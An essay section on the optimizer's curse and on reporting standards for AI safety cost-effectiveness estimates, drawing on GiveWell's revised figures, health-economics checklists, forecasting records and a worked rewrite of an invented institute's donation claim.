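Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. An option reaches the top partly because it is good and partly because the errors in its estimate happened to favour it.

Their simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each option's value with an error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option will typically expect a gain even though its true value is zero.

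The problem shrinks when some options really are better than others, but more slowly than the paper originally found. Smith and Winkler corrected the results in 2007 after a reader found an error in the simulation. When true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, even though the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time.

AI safety estimates have much larger errors. Suppose ten organizations each reduce risk at a true cost of $200 million per basis point, and a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The best-looking of the ten will typically appear about 35 times more cost-effective than it is, at around $6 million per basis point. With thirty organizations, the factor is about 110 and the apparent cost is below $2 million. A donor who compared more organizations would therefore find a lower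 estimate but get the same risk reduction per dollar.

The optimizer's curse can also lead donors to the wrong project. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal (2026) simulated 30 charities. Half had small errors in their estimates and half had errors four times as large, but true effects varied equally in both halves. The charity with the highest estimate came from the uncertain half 93% of the time, and was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring that half saved nearly twice as many lives. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* pointed to a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu that reached a similar conclusion about options whose estimates differ in reliability.

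### Correcting by formula

The standard remedy is a Bayesian adjustment like Karnofsky's, in which an estimate gets the weight

1 ÷ (1 + (d/s)²),

where s is the spread of the true values and d is the spread of the errors. In titotal's simulation, this gives 0.8 for the well-measured charities and 0.2 for the uncertain ones. After the adjustment, choosing the highest estimate picked the right half 75% of the time.

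The formula can also reverse a ranking when it is applied to logarithms. Suppose projects truly vary by a factor of ten. One project looks 100 times better than typical, but its estimate is typically off by a factor of 100. Its weight is 0.2, so the best guess is that it is 100<sup>0.2</sup>, or 2.5, times better. A second project looks ten times better than typical, and its estimate is typically off by a factor of about three. Its weight is 0.8, so the best guess is that it is 6.3 times better, and the second project should get the money.

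Muehlhauser called this solution "straightforward" in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. A former GiveWell analyst disagreed in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), arguing that the data needed to calculate s and d rarely exist for the causes in question. The analyst thought the formula replaced a hard problem with an easy one that requires something nobody has, and wrote that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution." For example, the analyst might put the chance that someone will build a computer emulation of a brain in the analyst's lifetime at one in 10,000, then at one in 100, then compromise on one in 1,000.

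The choice of d can decide which project gets the money. If the typical error for the first project were a factor of ten rather than 100, that project would be rated ten times better than typical and would be funded instead.

titotal adds further difficulties. If several estimates share a mistaken input, the error raises them all together and causes less misranking, so a formula that assumes independent errors will correct too much. This is likely in AI safety, where many estimates start from the same few guesses about risk. The curse also weakens if a few projects are truly far better than the rest, which many funders believe. And an analyst may already have removed some lucky errors by checking the leading options more carefully.

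In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) notes that a 2007 paper of his overlapped with Smith and Winkler's, and that both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Such methods can estimate the spread of true values from a whole set of options, which partly answers the objection about missing data. But they still require a rough idea of how large the errors are, as well as many comparable estimates, and the twelve rows contain estimates of different things.

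GiveWell doesn't apply a general formula either, but relies on close scrutiny and discounts for particular weaknesses. For deworming, where most of the evidence for higher incomes comes from one experiment, it multiplies the measured effect by 0.13. titotal doubts that this fully corrects for the selection effect, but found even less discussion of the problem elsewhere, and none in Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model. Among the AI estimates, Zhang made a rare informal correction, citing the selection effect as a reason to suspect that a favoured project reduced risk less than it seemed to.

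The objections are good reasons to distrust a precise corrected figure, but weaker reasons to leave an estimate uncorrected. Leaving it uncorrected gives it a weight of 1, which is also a guess and almost certainly a worse one. A donor can at least treat the lowest price in a list as the one most likely to be too low.

### Self-assessment and omitted harm

The two lowest cost estimates in the table are also the only two made by people from an organization that relied on donations about their own kind of work. Salamon's talk did not make entirely clear whose dollars she meant, but she soon used the figure to raise money. When a prospective donor asked on LessWrong why $1,000 should go to the Singularity Institute, she answered that it reduced risk at a rate she "might very crudely ballpark" at eight present lives per dollar donated.

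Two rows are weak evidence, and they differ in date and subject from most of the others. Resilient food is a better comparison because an organization and an outsider both estimated its price. ALLFED's estimate is about 160 times lower than Buhl's, but some of that gap exists because they counted different harms, so it doesn't measure bias alone.

Such gaps can arise without dishonesty. People tend to work for the organization whose case they find most convincing, so the optimizer's curse applies to their choice of employer too. Someone who overestimates the value of resilient food is more likely to join ALLFED and then sincerely report that overestimate. Funders have a different incentive, since they waste their own money when they overestimate the value of their grants.

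The AI prices could also be too low because most of them leave out the chance that safety work increases the risk. If a project has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing an equal amount of harm, Impact List's $120 million rises to $600 million. With the 49% chance of harm that Karnofsky gives his own actions, it rises to $6 billion. A model that includes only positive effects may even rank a harmful project first.

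NunoSempere considers three responses. A funder can fund only work that seems unlikely to backfire, such as interpretability. It can accept that some grants will do harm. Or it can argue that the main damage, drawing attention to how powerful AI could become, has already happened and that new grants will add little. The last argument is plausible now that more than a billion people use AI, but it does not apply to Dickens's worry that safety research makes AI products easier to sell, because that effect would continue with each new grant.

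## Standards for making and checking impact estimates

GiveWell has published estimates of the cost of saving a life since at least 2009. It can use randomized trials and household surveys that AI safety lacks, but its estimates have changed a great deal, so its record is a useful guide to what AI safety organizations can reasonably promise.

### GiveWell's changing cost per life

VillageReach, a nonprofit that improves the delivery of medical supplies in rural Africa, was GiveWell's top-rated charity from July 2009 to November 2011. GiveWell (2011) estimated that VillageReach's pilot project in Mozambique had vaccinated one additional child for every $41 it spent. Figures in a reference work on global health implied that $15 per vaccinated child corresponds to $200 per death averted, so $41 per child corresponded to about $545 per death averted. GiveWell called this conservative. For the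 planned expansion, the same conversion gave $400 or $800 per death averted, depending on which overheads GiveWell counted.

Later findings weakened both halves of the calculation. GiveWell checked another figure from the same reference work, the one for deworming, and found errors that had made it wrong by a factor of about 100. According to GiveWell (2017), it has since done its own analysis for every grant it considers. In July 2012, GiveWell's *Rethinking VillageReach's pilot project* reported that vaccination had also risen sharply in a neighbouring province where VillageReach did not work, and that other aid money might explain part of the increase in both provinces. GiveWell could no longer be confident that VillageReach had caused the improvement, though it did not conclude that the project had failed. By then, donors had given over $2 million on GiveWell's recommendation.

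The estimate for bed nets rose from $1,600 per life saved at the end of 2011 to $2,300 a year later. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts it at $5,500 for money given in 2022 to 2024, and the other three top charities at $3,500 to $4,500. These figures are averages, and the cost varies a lot by place. For vitamin A supplements, GiveWell's podcast gives a range of $1,000 to $8,500.

Estimates can also turn out too pessimistic. GiveWell's *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) compares what it expected from two grants in Nigeria with what it believed a few years later:

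| Grant | Money spent | Deaths averted, original forecast | Deaths averted, later estimate | Cost per death, forecast | Cost per death, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $17 million | 4,300 | 7,900 | $4,000 | $2,200 |
| Vitamin A supplements | $5.5 million | 2,200 | 450 | $2,500 | $12,000 |

The vaccination programme cost about $20 per child instead of $40. The vitamin A programme did worse because fewer children were deficient than GiveWell had thought, and more would have received supplements anyway. The later figures are still estimates, because prevented deaths can't be counted directly.

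GiveWell's researchers also forecast smaller results, making 660 forecasts between 2021 and 2023. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reviews the 198 resolved forecasts about grants. Unlikely events generally happened slightly more often than forecast, and likely events slightly less often. For example, events given a 17% chance on average happened 25% of the time. GiveWell describes its score as "reasonable" but published a calibration chart without the score, so it can't be compared with Open Philanthropy's Brier score of 0.217.

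The review was useful mainly for what it revealed about the questions. In January 2022, researchers gave a 60% chance that a water treatment grant would look at least six to eight times as cost-effective as cash transfers by April 2023. By then, they had too little new data to update the analysis, so they could not score the forecast. They also noticed that they and their grantees often underestimated how long things would take.

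### Rules from health economics and government

*Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement* (Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, 2022) gives health economists a 28-item checklist for reporting studies that compare the costs and results of treatments. Authors should report what they compared the treatment with, whose costs and benefits they counted, the time horizon, the discount rate, the year of the prices, every input with its uncertainty, and how that uncertainty affects the findings. They should also disclose who paid for the study and any conflicts of interest, and say whether they wrote an analysis plan and whether their model is public.

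Most of this applies to AI safety, because an analyst can report these choices without observing the outcome. The choices matter at least as much there, as the effect of the Center for AI Safety's 20% discount rate showed. In AI safety, the items on measuring outcomes can be applied only to proxies.

A checklist also can't make an input correct, and people misuse checklists. Husereau and colleagues strongly discourage turning CHEERS into a score, and they cite a sample of 50 articles, only 42% of which had used the earlier version appropriately. Two reviews of nine studies each still used the new version to score them. The average score was 62% in *In-hospital costs of malignant brain tumor surgery*, and the median was 59% in *Economic Evaluations of mHealth Interventions for the Management of Type 2 Diabetes*, which covers care delivered through mobile devices. Neither review found a study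 that reported an analysis plan. In the surgery review, eight of the nine studies disclosed conflicts of interest, but none showed how uncertainty affected its findings. AI safety organizations using a checklist would probably follow the same pattern, complying well with the items that take only one sentence to report.

Governments have rules for weighing small risks to many people. US agencies value a statistical life at $10 million, which lets them put a price on a reduction in risk once they know its size. The figure does not help determine whether a project reduces the risk at all, which is the main difficulty with AI safety.

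In Circular A-4, issued in 2003, the White House budget office told US agencies to include a formal probability analysis of uncertainty for regulations with effects above $1 billion a year. It makes sense for funders to match the analysis to the amount at stake too, since a $39,000 grant doesn't need the same analysis as a year's budget. Where agencies could not quantify an important benefit, the office recommended a break-even analysis, which means calculating how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost.

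Break-even analysis suits existential risk well. The invented institute spends $10 million a year, which would save 2,000 people if spent on bed nets at $5,000 per life. To do as well for people now alive, the institute has to lower the risk of extinction by 2,000 in 8 billion, or one in 4 million. At $10 million per life, it has to lower the risk by only one in 8 billion. Whether it achieves either reduction is still a guess, but donors can see how large a reduction they would have to believe in.

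### Saying what the number means

Anyone who publishes an impact estimate should state which risk it covers and over what period, whether the reduction is absolute or relative, whose lives it counts, and whether it describes the average dollar or the next one. This takes only a paragraph, which could have prevented the argument about whose dollars Salamon meant in 2009 and would have made NunoSempere's 83-fold conversion error much easier to catch.

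The weakness of this standard is that people repeat numbers without the accompanying paragraph. Salamon told her audience not to trust her calculation too much, but "eight lives per dollar" still spread. Choosing a better unit helps a little. "A one in 4 million chance of preventing extinction" is harder to misread than "2,000 lives saved", although they are the same claim.

Estimates should also come with intervals. Of the twelve estimates compared in the previous section, only five had one, and two more were given as ranges. Intervals matter most when an estimate is close to a funding bar. In GiveWell's webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), Alex Cohen said that the vaccination grant was close to the bar when GiveWell first considered it, and that rejecting it would have been a mistake. He warned against treating a programme estimated at 8 times the benchmark as clearly below a bar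 of 10 times.

When an estimate is a guess, its interval is also a guess, and analysts tend to make it too narrow. In GiveWell's two lookbacks, which offer a rough test, the estimates changed by factors of 1.8 and 4.9 within a few years, even though they drew on trials and surveys. An AI safety estimate with an interval narrower than a factor of five in each direction is almost certainly overconfident.

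Many intervals that honestly reflect the analyst's uncertainty will be so wide that they rule out very little, so the analyst should also name the inputs that matter most and the value of each at which the recommendation would change. A reader who can't judge whether $60 to $41,000 per life is reasonable may well have a view on one of those inputs, such as how much of the risk safety research can remove.

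### Showing the working and its mistakes

GiveWell (2023) lists 43 changes made to its cost-effectiveness model that year, usually with the percentage effect of each. Researchers replaced a "rough guess" of 6% for the value of avoided medical costs with a modelled 20%, which raised the estimates for four charities by roughly 5% to 15%. A new method of estimating vaccination rates raised the result for one Nigerian state by 46% and lowered it for all the others by 13% to 91%. At least five of the changes corrected mistakes. Readers can copy GiveWell's spreadsheet and enter their own values for some inputs.

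All this takes a lot of work. GiveWell reports more than 70,000 hours of research a year, about 35 people working full time. A training programme with five employees can't match that, but it could keep dated versions of a one-page spreadsheet.

A public model can also lead readers to trust guesses more than they should, as happened with Rethink Priorities' default inputs. Publishing still seems better, because hidden mistakes last longer. The deworming error remained in a prominent reference work that had not published its full calculations.

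Corrections need to be as easy to find as the original claim. GiveWell published its lookbacks on 9 July 2025, found an error on 21 July, and added a dated notice at the top of the page. It had said that $120 million for the vaccination programme had averted or would avert about 27,000 deaths, and the corrected figure was 45,000. It also withdrew its original headline comparison as misleading because it had included money not yet spent. By contrast, Salamon corrected her claim only in a comment thread.

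Organizations have a good reason to resist this standard, because candour can cost them donations. VillageReach gave GiveWell the data that made the reassessment possible. In 2012 GiveWell called VillageReach's evaluation the best it had seen from a nonprofit studying its own programme, and said it was seriously considering recommending more donations because VillageReach had been honest about its struggles. A reader asked in December 2013 what had come of this, and the reply was that GiveWell had never gone ahead. GiveWell may well have had better uses for the money. But funders who want visible retractions will have to reward them, or at least not punish groups for corrections that less open competitors would never have made.

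### Forecasts that someone else can score

An organization can't show that it reduced existential risk, but it can forecast what will happen by a certain date. Writing a forecast takes a few minutes, but scoring it is harder. GiveWell's experience suggests that the event should not depend on the forecaster finishing an analysis, the deadline should allow for delays, and the wording should define success in advance. Forecasts of what would happen without the money, like FutureSearch's, are also useful.

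Even good proxy forecasts can give a misleading picture of progress. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from the forecasting site Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Someone who had tracked only benchmarks would have concluded that the forecasters were too cautious about AI, the opposite of what the number of papers suggested. A safety organization should therefore forecast several kinds of result, including at least one that it doesn't control, such as whether an AI developer adopts its method.

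Someone outside the organization should do the scoring. For example, the water treatment grant that GiveWell could not score in 2023 paid for chlorine dispensers beside wells and other water points. GiveWell had expected about half of the people there to use them. The grantee's own monitoring suggested much higher use than a separate study found, so GiveWell paid an outside group to repeat the survey. GiveWell now thinks only about a sixth used the chlorine. It attributes most of the discrepancy to survey staff departing from the written method, for instance in how they chose households. There were three or four such biases, none of which required dishonesty, and they multiplied. Three biases that each inflate a result by 44% are together enough to triple it.

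Outside scoring costs money, and outsiders may miss things that only insiders know, as Sempere found with the Long-Term Future Fund's early grants. For small grants, the check could cost more than it is worth. A funder could instead have an outsider score a random tenth of its predictions, which would discourage the funder from scoring the rest too generously.

### What short forecasts reveal about long ones

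Muehlhauser studied old collections of long-range forecasts, and commissioned a new study of them, to find out whether people who score well on one-year questions can also be trusted about the next century, but he learned little. Some forecasts were clear enough to judge, such as one from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Others were too vague, such as one from 1964 that there would be "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, which didn't define "reliable".

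Even the clear forecasts were hard to learn from. Forecasters had rarely stated probabilities, so nobody could measure their calibration. There was usually no simple baseline for comparison, such as extending the existing trend, so nobody could tell difficult forecasts from easy ones. Muehlhauser also found few signs that anyone had planned to check the results, so forecasters had little reason to be careful.

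The psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments avoided most of these problems, but they mainly covered shorter periods. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project ran for one to six months. An earlier project asked about events up to 25 years ahead, but the results Tetlock published in 2005 mostly covered five years or less. Accuracy had fallen towards chance by five years, though less than Muehlhauser had assumed from other people's descriptions of the results.

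The questions also differ. Tetlock asked about things like elections and defence spending, where a forecaster can start from how often something has happened before, but an AI catastrophe has no such history. The probabilities are also far smaller. A forecaster who gives events a 1% probability needs about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one happen. For one-in-a-million events, the number is about 3 million. No record of short-term forecasts could therefore confirm that someone is good at estimating probabilities this small.

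Short-term calibration is still worth checking because it can expose bad forecasters. If someone's 90% forecasts come true only 60% of the time, donors have good reason to distrust their estimate of AI risk. Good short-term calibration doesn't show that the estimate is reliable, because short-term forecasting is a much easier test. Direct evidence of long-term calibration will take a while to accumulate. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, the funder began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, so any ten-year forecasts it made that year came due only in 2026.

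### Second estimates and disclosed interests

Buhl spent 15 to 20 hours on her estimate for resilient food and arrived at a cost about 160 times higher than ALLFED's. A second estimate that takes this long costs very little compared with a large grant. The second analyst should receive a description of the project but not the first analyst's numbers, because people tend to adjust towards a figure they have already seen.

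AI safety analysts often borrow the same guesses, so a second estimate is worth more if it uses different data. GiveWell's best second estimate did this. Provinces in the Democratic Republic of Congo received bed nets at different times, so researchers compared children born just before a distribution with those born just after it. They found a fall in child mortality close to the 25% GiveWell had expected.

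AI safety has no equivalent for extinction, but its organizations could borrow a weaker method that GiveWell used for policy work. A nonprofit had helped Tanzania's government supply amoxicillin, an antibiotic used for pneumonia, and its availability in clinics rose from about 50% in 2017 to 90% in 2022. Because the government might have managed this alone, GiveWell looked at medicines the project had not targeted and found that their availability had also risen, but more slowly. A group that lobbies for one AI bill could similarly compare its progress with that of bills the group did not work on. Bills differ more than medicines do, so this comparison would be suggestive at best.

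A simpler check, which one person can do alone, is to scale an estimate up and see whether the result is plausible. Hoffman does this with cost-per-life figures in *A drowning child is hard to find*. About 10 million people a year die of infectious, maternal, newborn and nutritional causes. Saving them all at $5,000 each would cost $50 billion a year, so only a limited amount of money can save lives at that price. Salamon's estimate fails a similar test when scaled up to Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending.

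Disclosing interests takes one sentence, so there is little excuse for omitting it, but it is the weakest of these standards. A donor who learns that ALLFED's staff worked on its estimate still doesn't know whether to divide the result by 2 or by 160. Disclosure is most useful for showing that a claim needs a second estimate.

### Whether to publish at all

Some people think organizations should not publish such numbers in any form. GiveWell came close to this view about its own field in 2013, when *The moral case for giving doesn’t rely on questionable quantitative estimates* argued that the claim that a certain sum saves a life is "both open to reasonable attack and unnecessary to make the core point". It instead offers a fact that is easier to defend, which is that about $900 of a $1,000 donation to GiveDirectly reaches people who live on some 65 cents a day, enough to roughly double the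 consumption of a family of four for a year.

Commenters replied that the size of the number matters. One pointed out that $200 is about a week's work at the minimum wage, while $2,000 is about two months' work. Another said he had become less willing to donate as GiveWell's estimate of the cost to save a life rose. Both comments show that donors act on these figures, which is a reason to provide them and to worry about errors in them.

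The case against publishing impact estimates is much stronger for AI safety than for global health. The estimates for AI safety work aren't based on trials, and published cost-effectiveness figures differ by a factor of 34,000. A nonprofit that quotes such a figure to donors is mostly advertising. It could instead report how many researchers it trained, what they now do and what the training cost, then explain why that should reduce risk. Readers could then dispute the explanation instead of a number nobody can check.

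The usual reply is that funding decisions imply numbers anyway. If only present lives count, a donor who gives the invented institute $10 million instead of buying bed nets is acting as if the grant had at least a one in 4 million chance of preventing extinction. Writing this assumption down makes it easier for others to correct.

That is right about funders who choose between causes, but their decision implies only a minimum impact, not an estimate, and they can write the minimum down without putting it in a fundraising appeal. Funders also have other ways to choose within a cause, such as comparing the records of two similar groups. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* says that GiveWell would be determined to make formal estimates work, despite its misgivings, if it thought they were the only way to allocate money.

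Large funders should probably publish their estimates and the models behind them, because they have to compare causes and have the resources to check the estimates. Individual nonprofits should instead lead with proxy outcomes and a break-even figure. If they do publish a cost per life, it should meet all the standards above.

### One claim, rewritten

Suppose the invented institute's website says, "Every $250 you give us saves a life." That is the director's original figure. Allowing for diminishing returns and for other donors raised it to about $1,560. Here is a version that would meet the standards:

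> **Version 2, 1 December 2026.** We estimate that our next $10 million will lower the chance that AI causes human extinction this century by 0.8 in a million. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, that is 6,400 expected lives at about $1,560 each, though the money will almost certainly save nobody. Our 90% range is $60 to $41,000 per life. The result depends mostly on our guesses that the whole field can remove 5% of a 10% risk and that we supply a thousandth of the field's effect. If the field can remove less than 1.4% of the risk, bed nets at $5,500 per life are better value. We have not allowed for the possibility that our work does harm. We see a 60% chance that at least two AI developers will publicly confirm by 31 December 2028 that they use our testing method, and a 45% chance without this money. A reviewer chosen by our largest donor will score the forecast. If no developer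 has adopted the method by then, we will halve our estimate of our own share, which would raise the cost to about $3,100 per life. Our director, whose salary comes from donations, made this estimate. An outside analyst who had not seen it arrived at $20,000 per life. Our spreadsheet and every earlier version are public. In version 1 we claimed $250 per life because we used our average effect instead of the effect of new money and ignored other donors who might have paid. We have withdrawn that version and written to everyone who gave after reading it.

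The range assumes that each of the two guesses could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and that the errors are independent. Multiplying the two worst cases would give a wider range, but both are unlikely to happen at once. The spreadsheet should also report the average reduction in risk across the range. This average would be several times larger than the central estimate because a few very favourable combinations of values dominate it, and a donor should know how much of the case for giving depends on them.

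In January 2029 the reviewer can check whether developers adopted the method. The estimate of 0.8 in a million will be no easier to check than it was in 2026, but the institute will already have committed to lowering it if the work goes unused.
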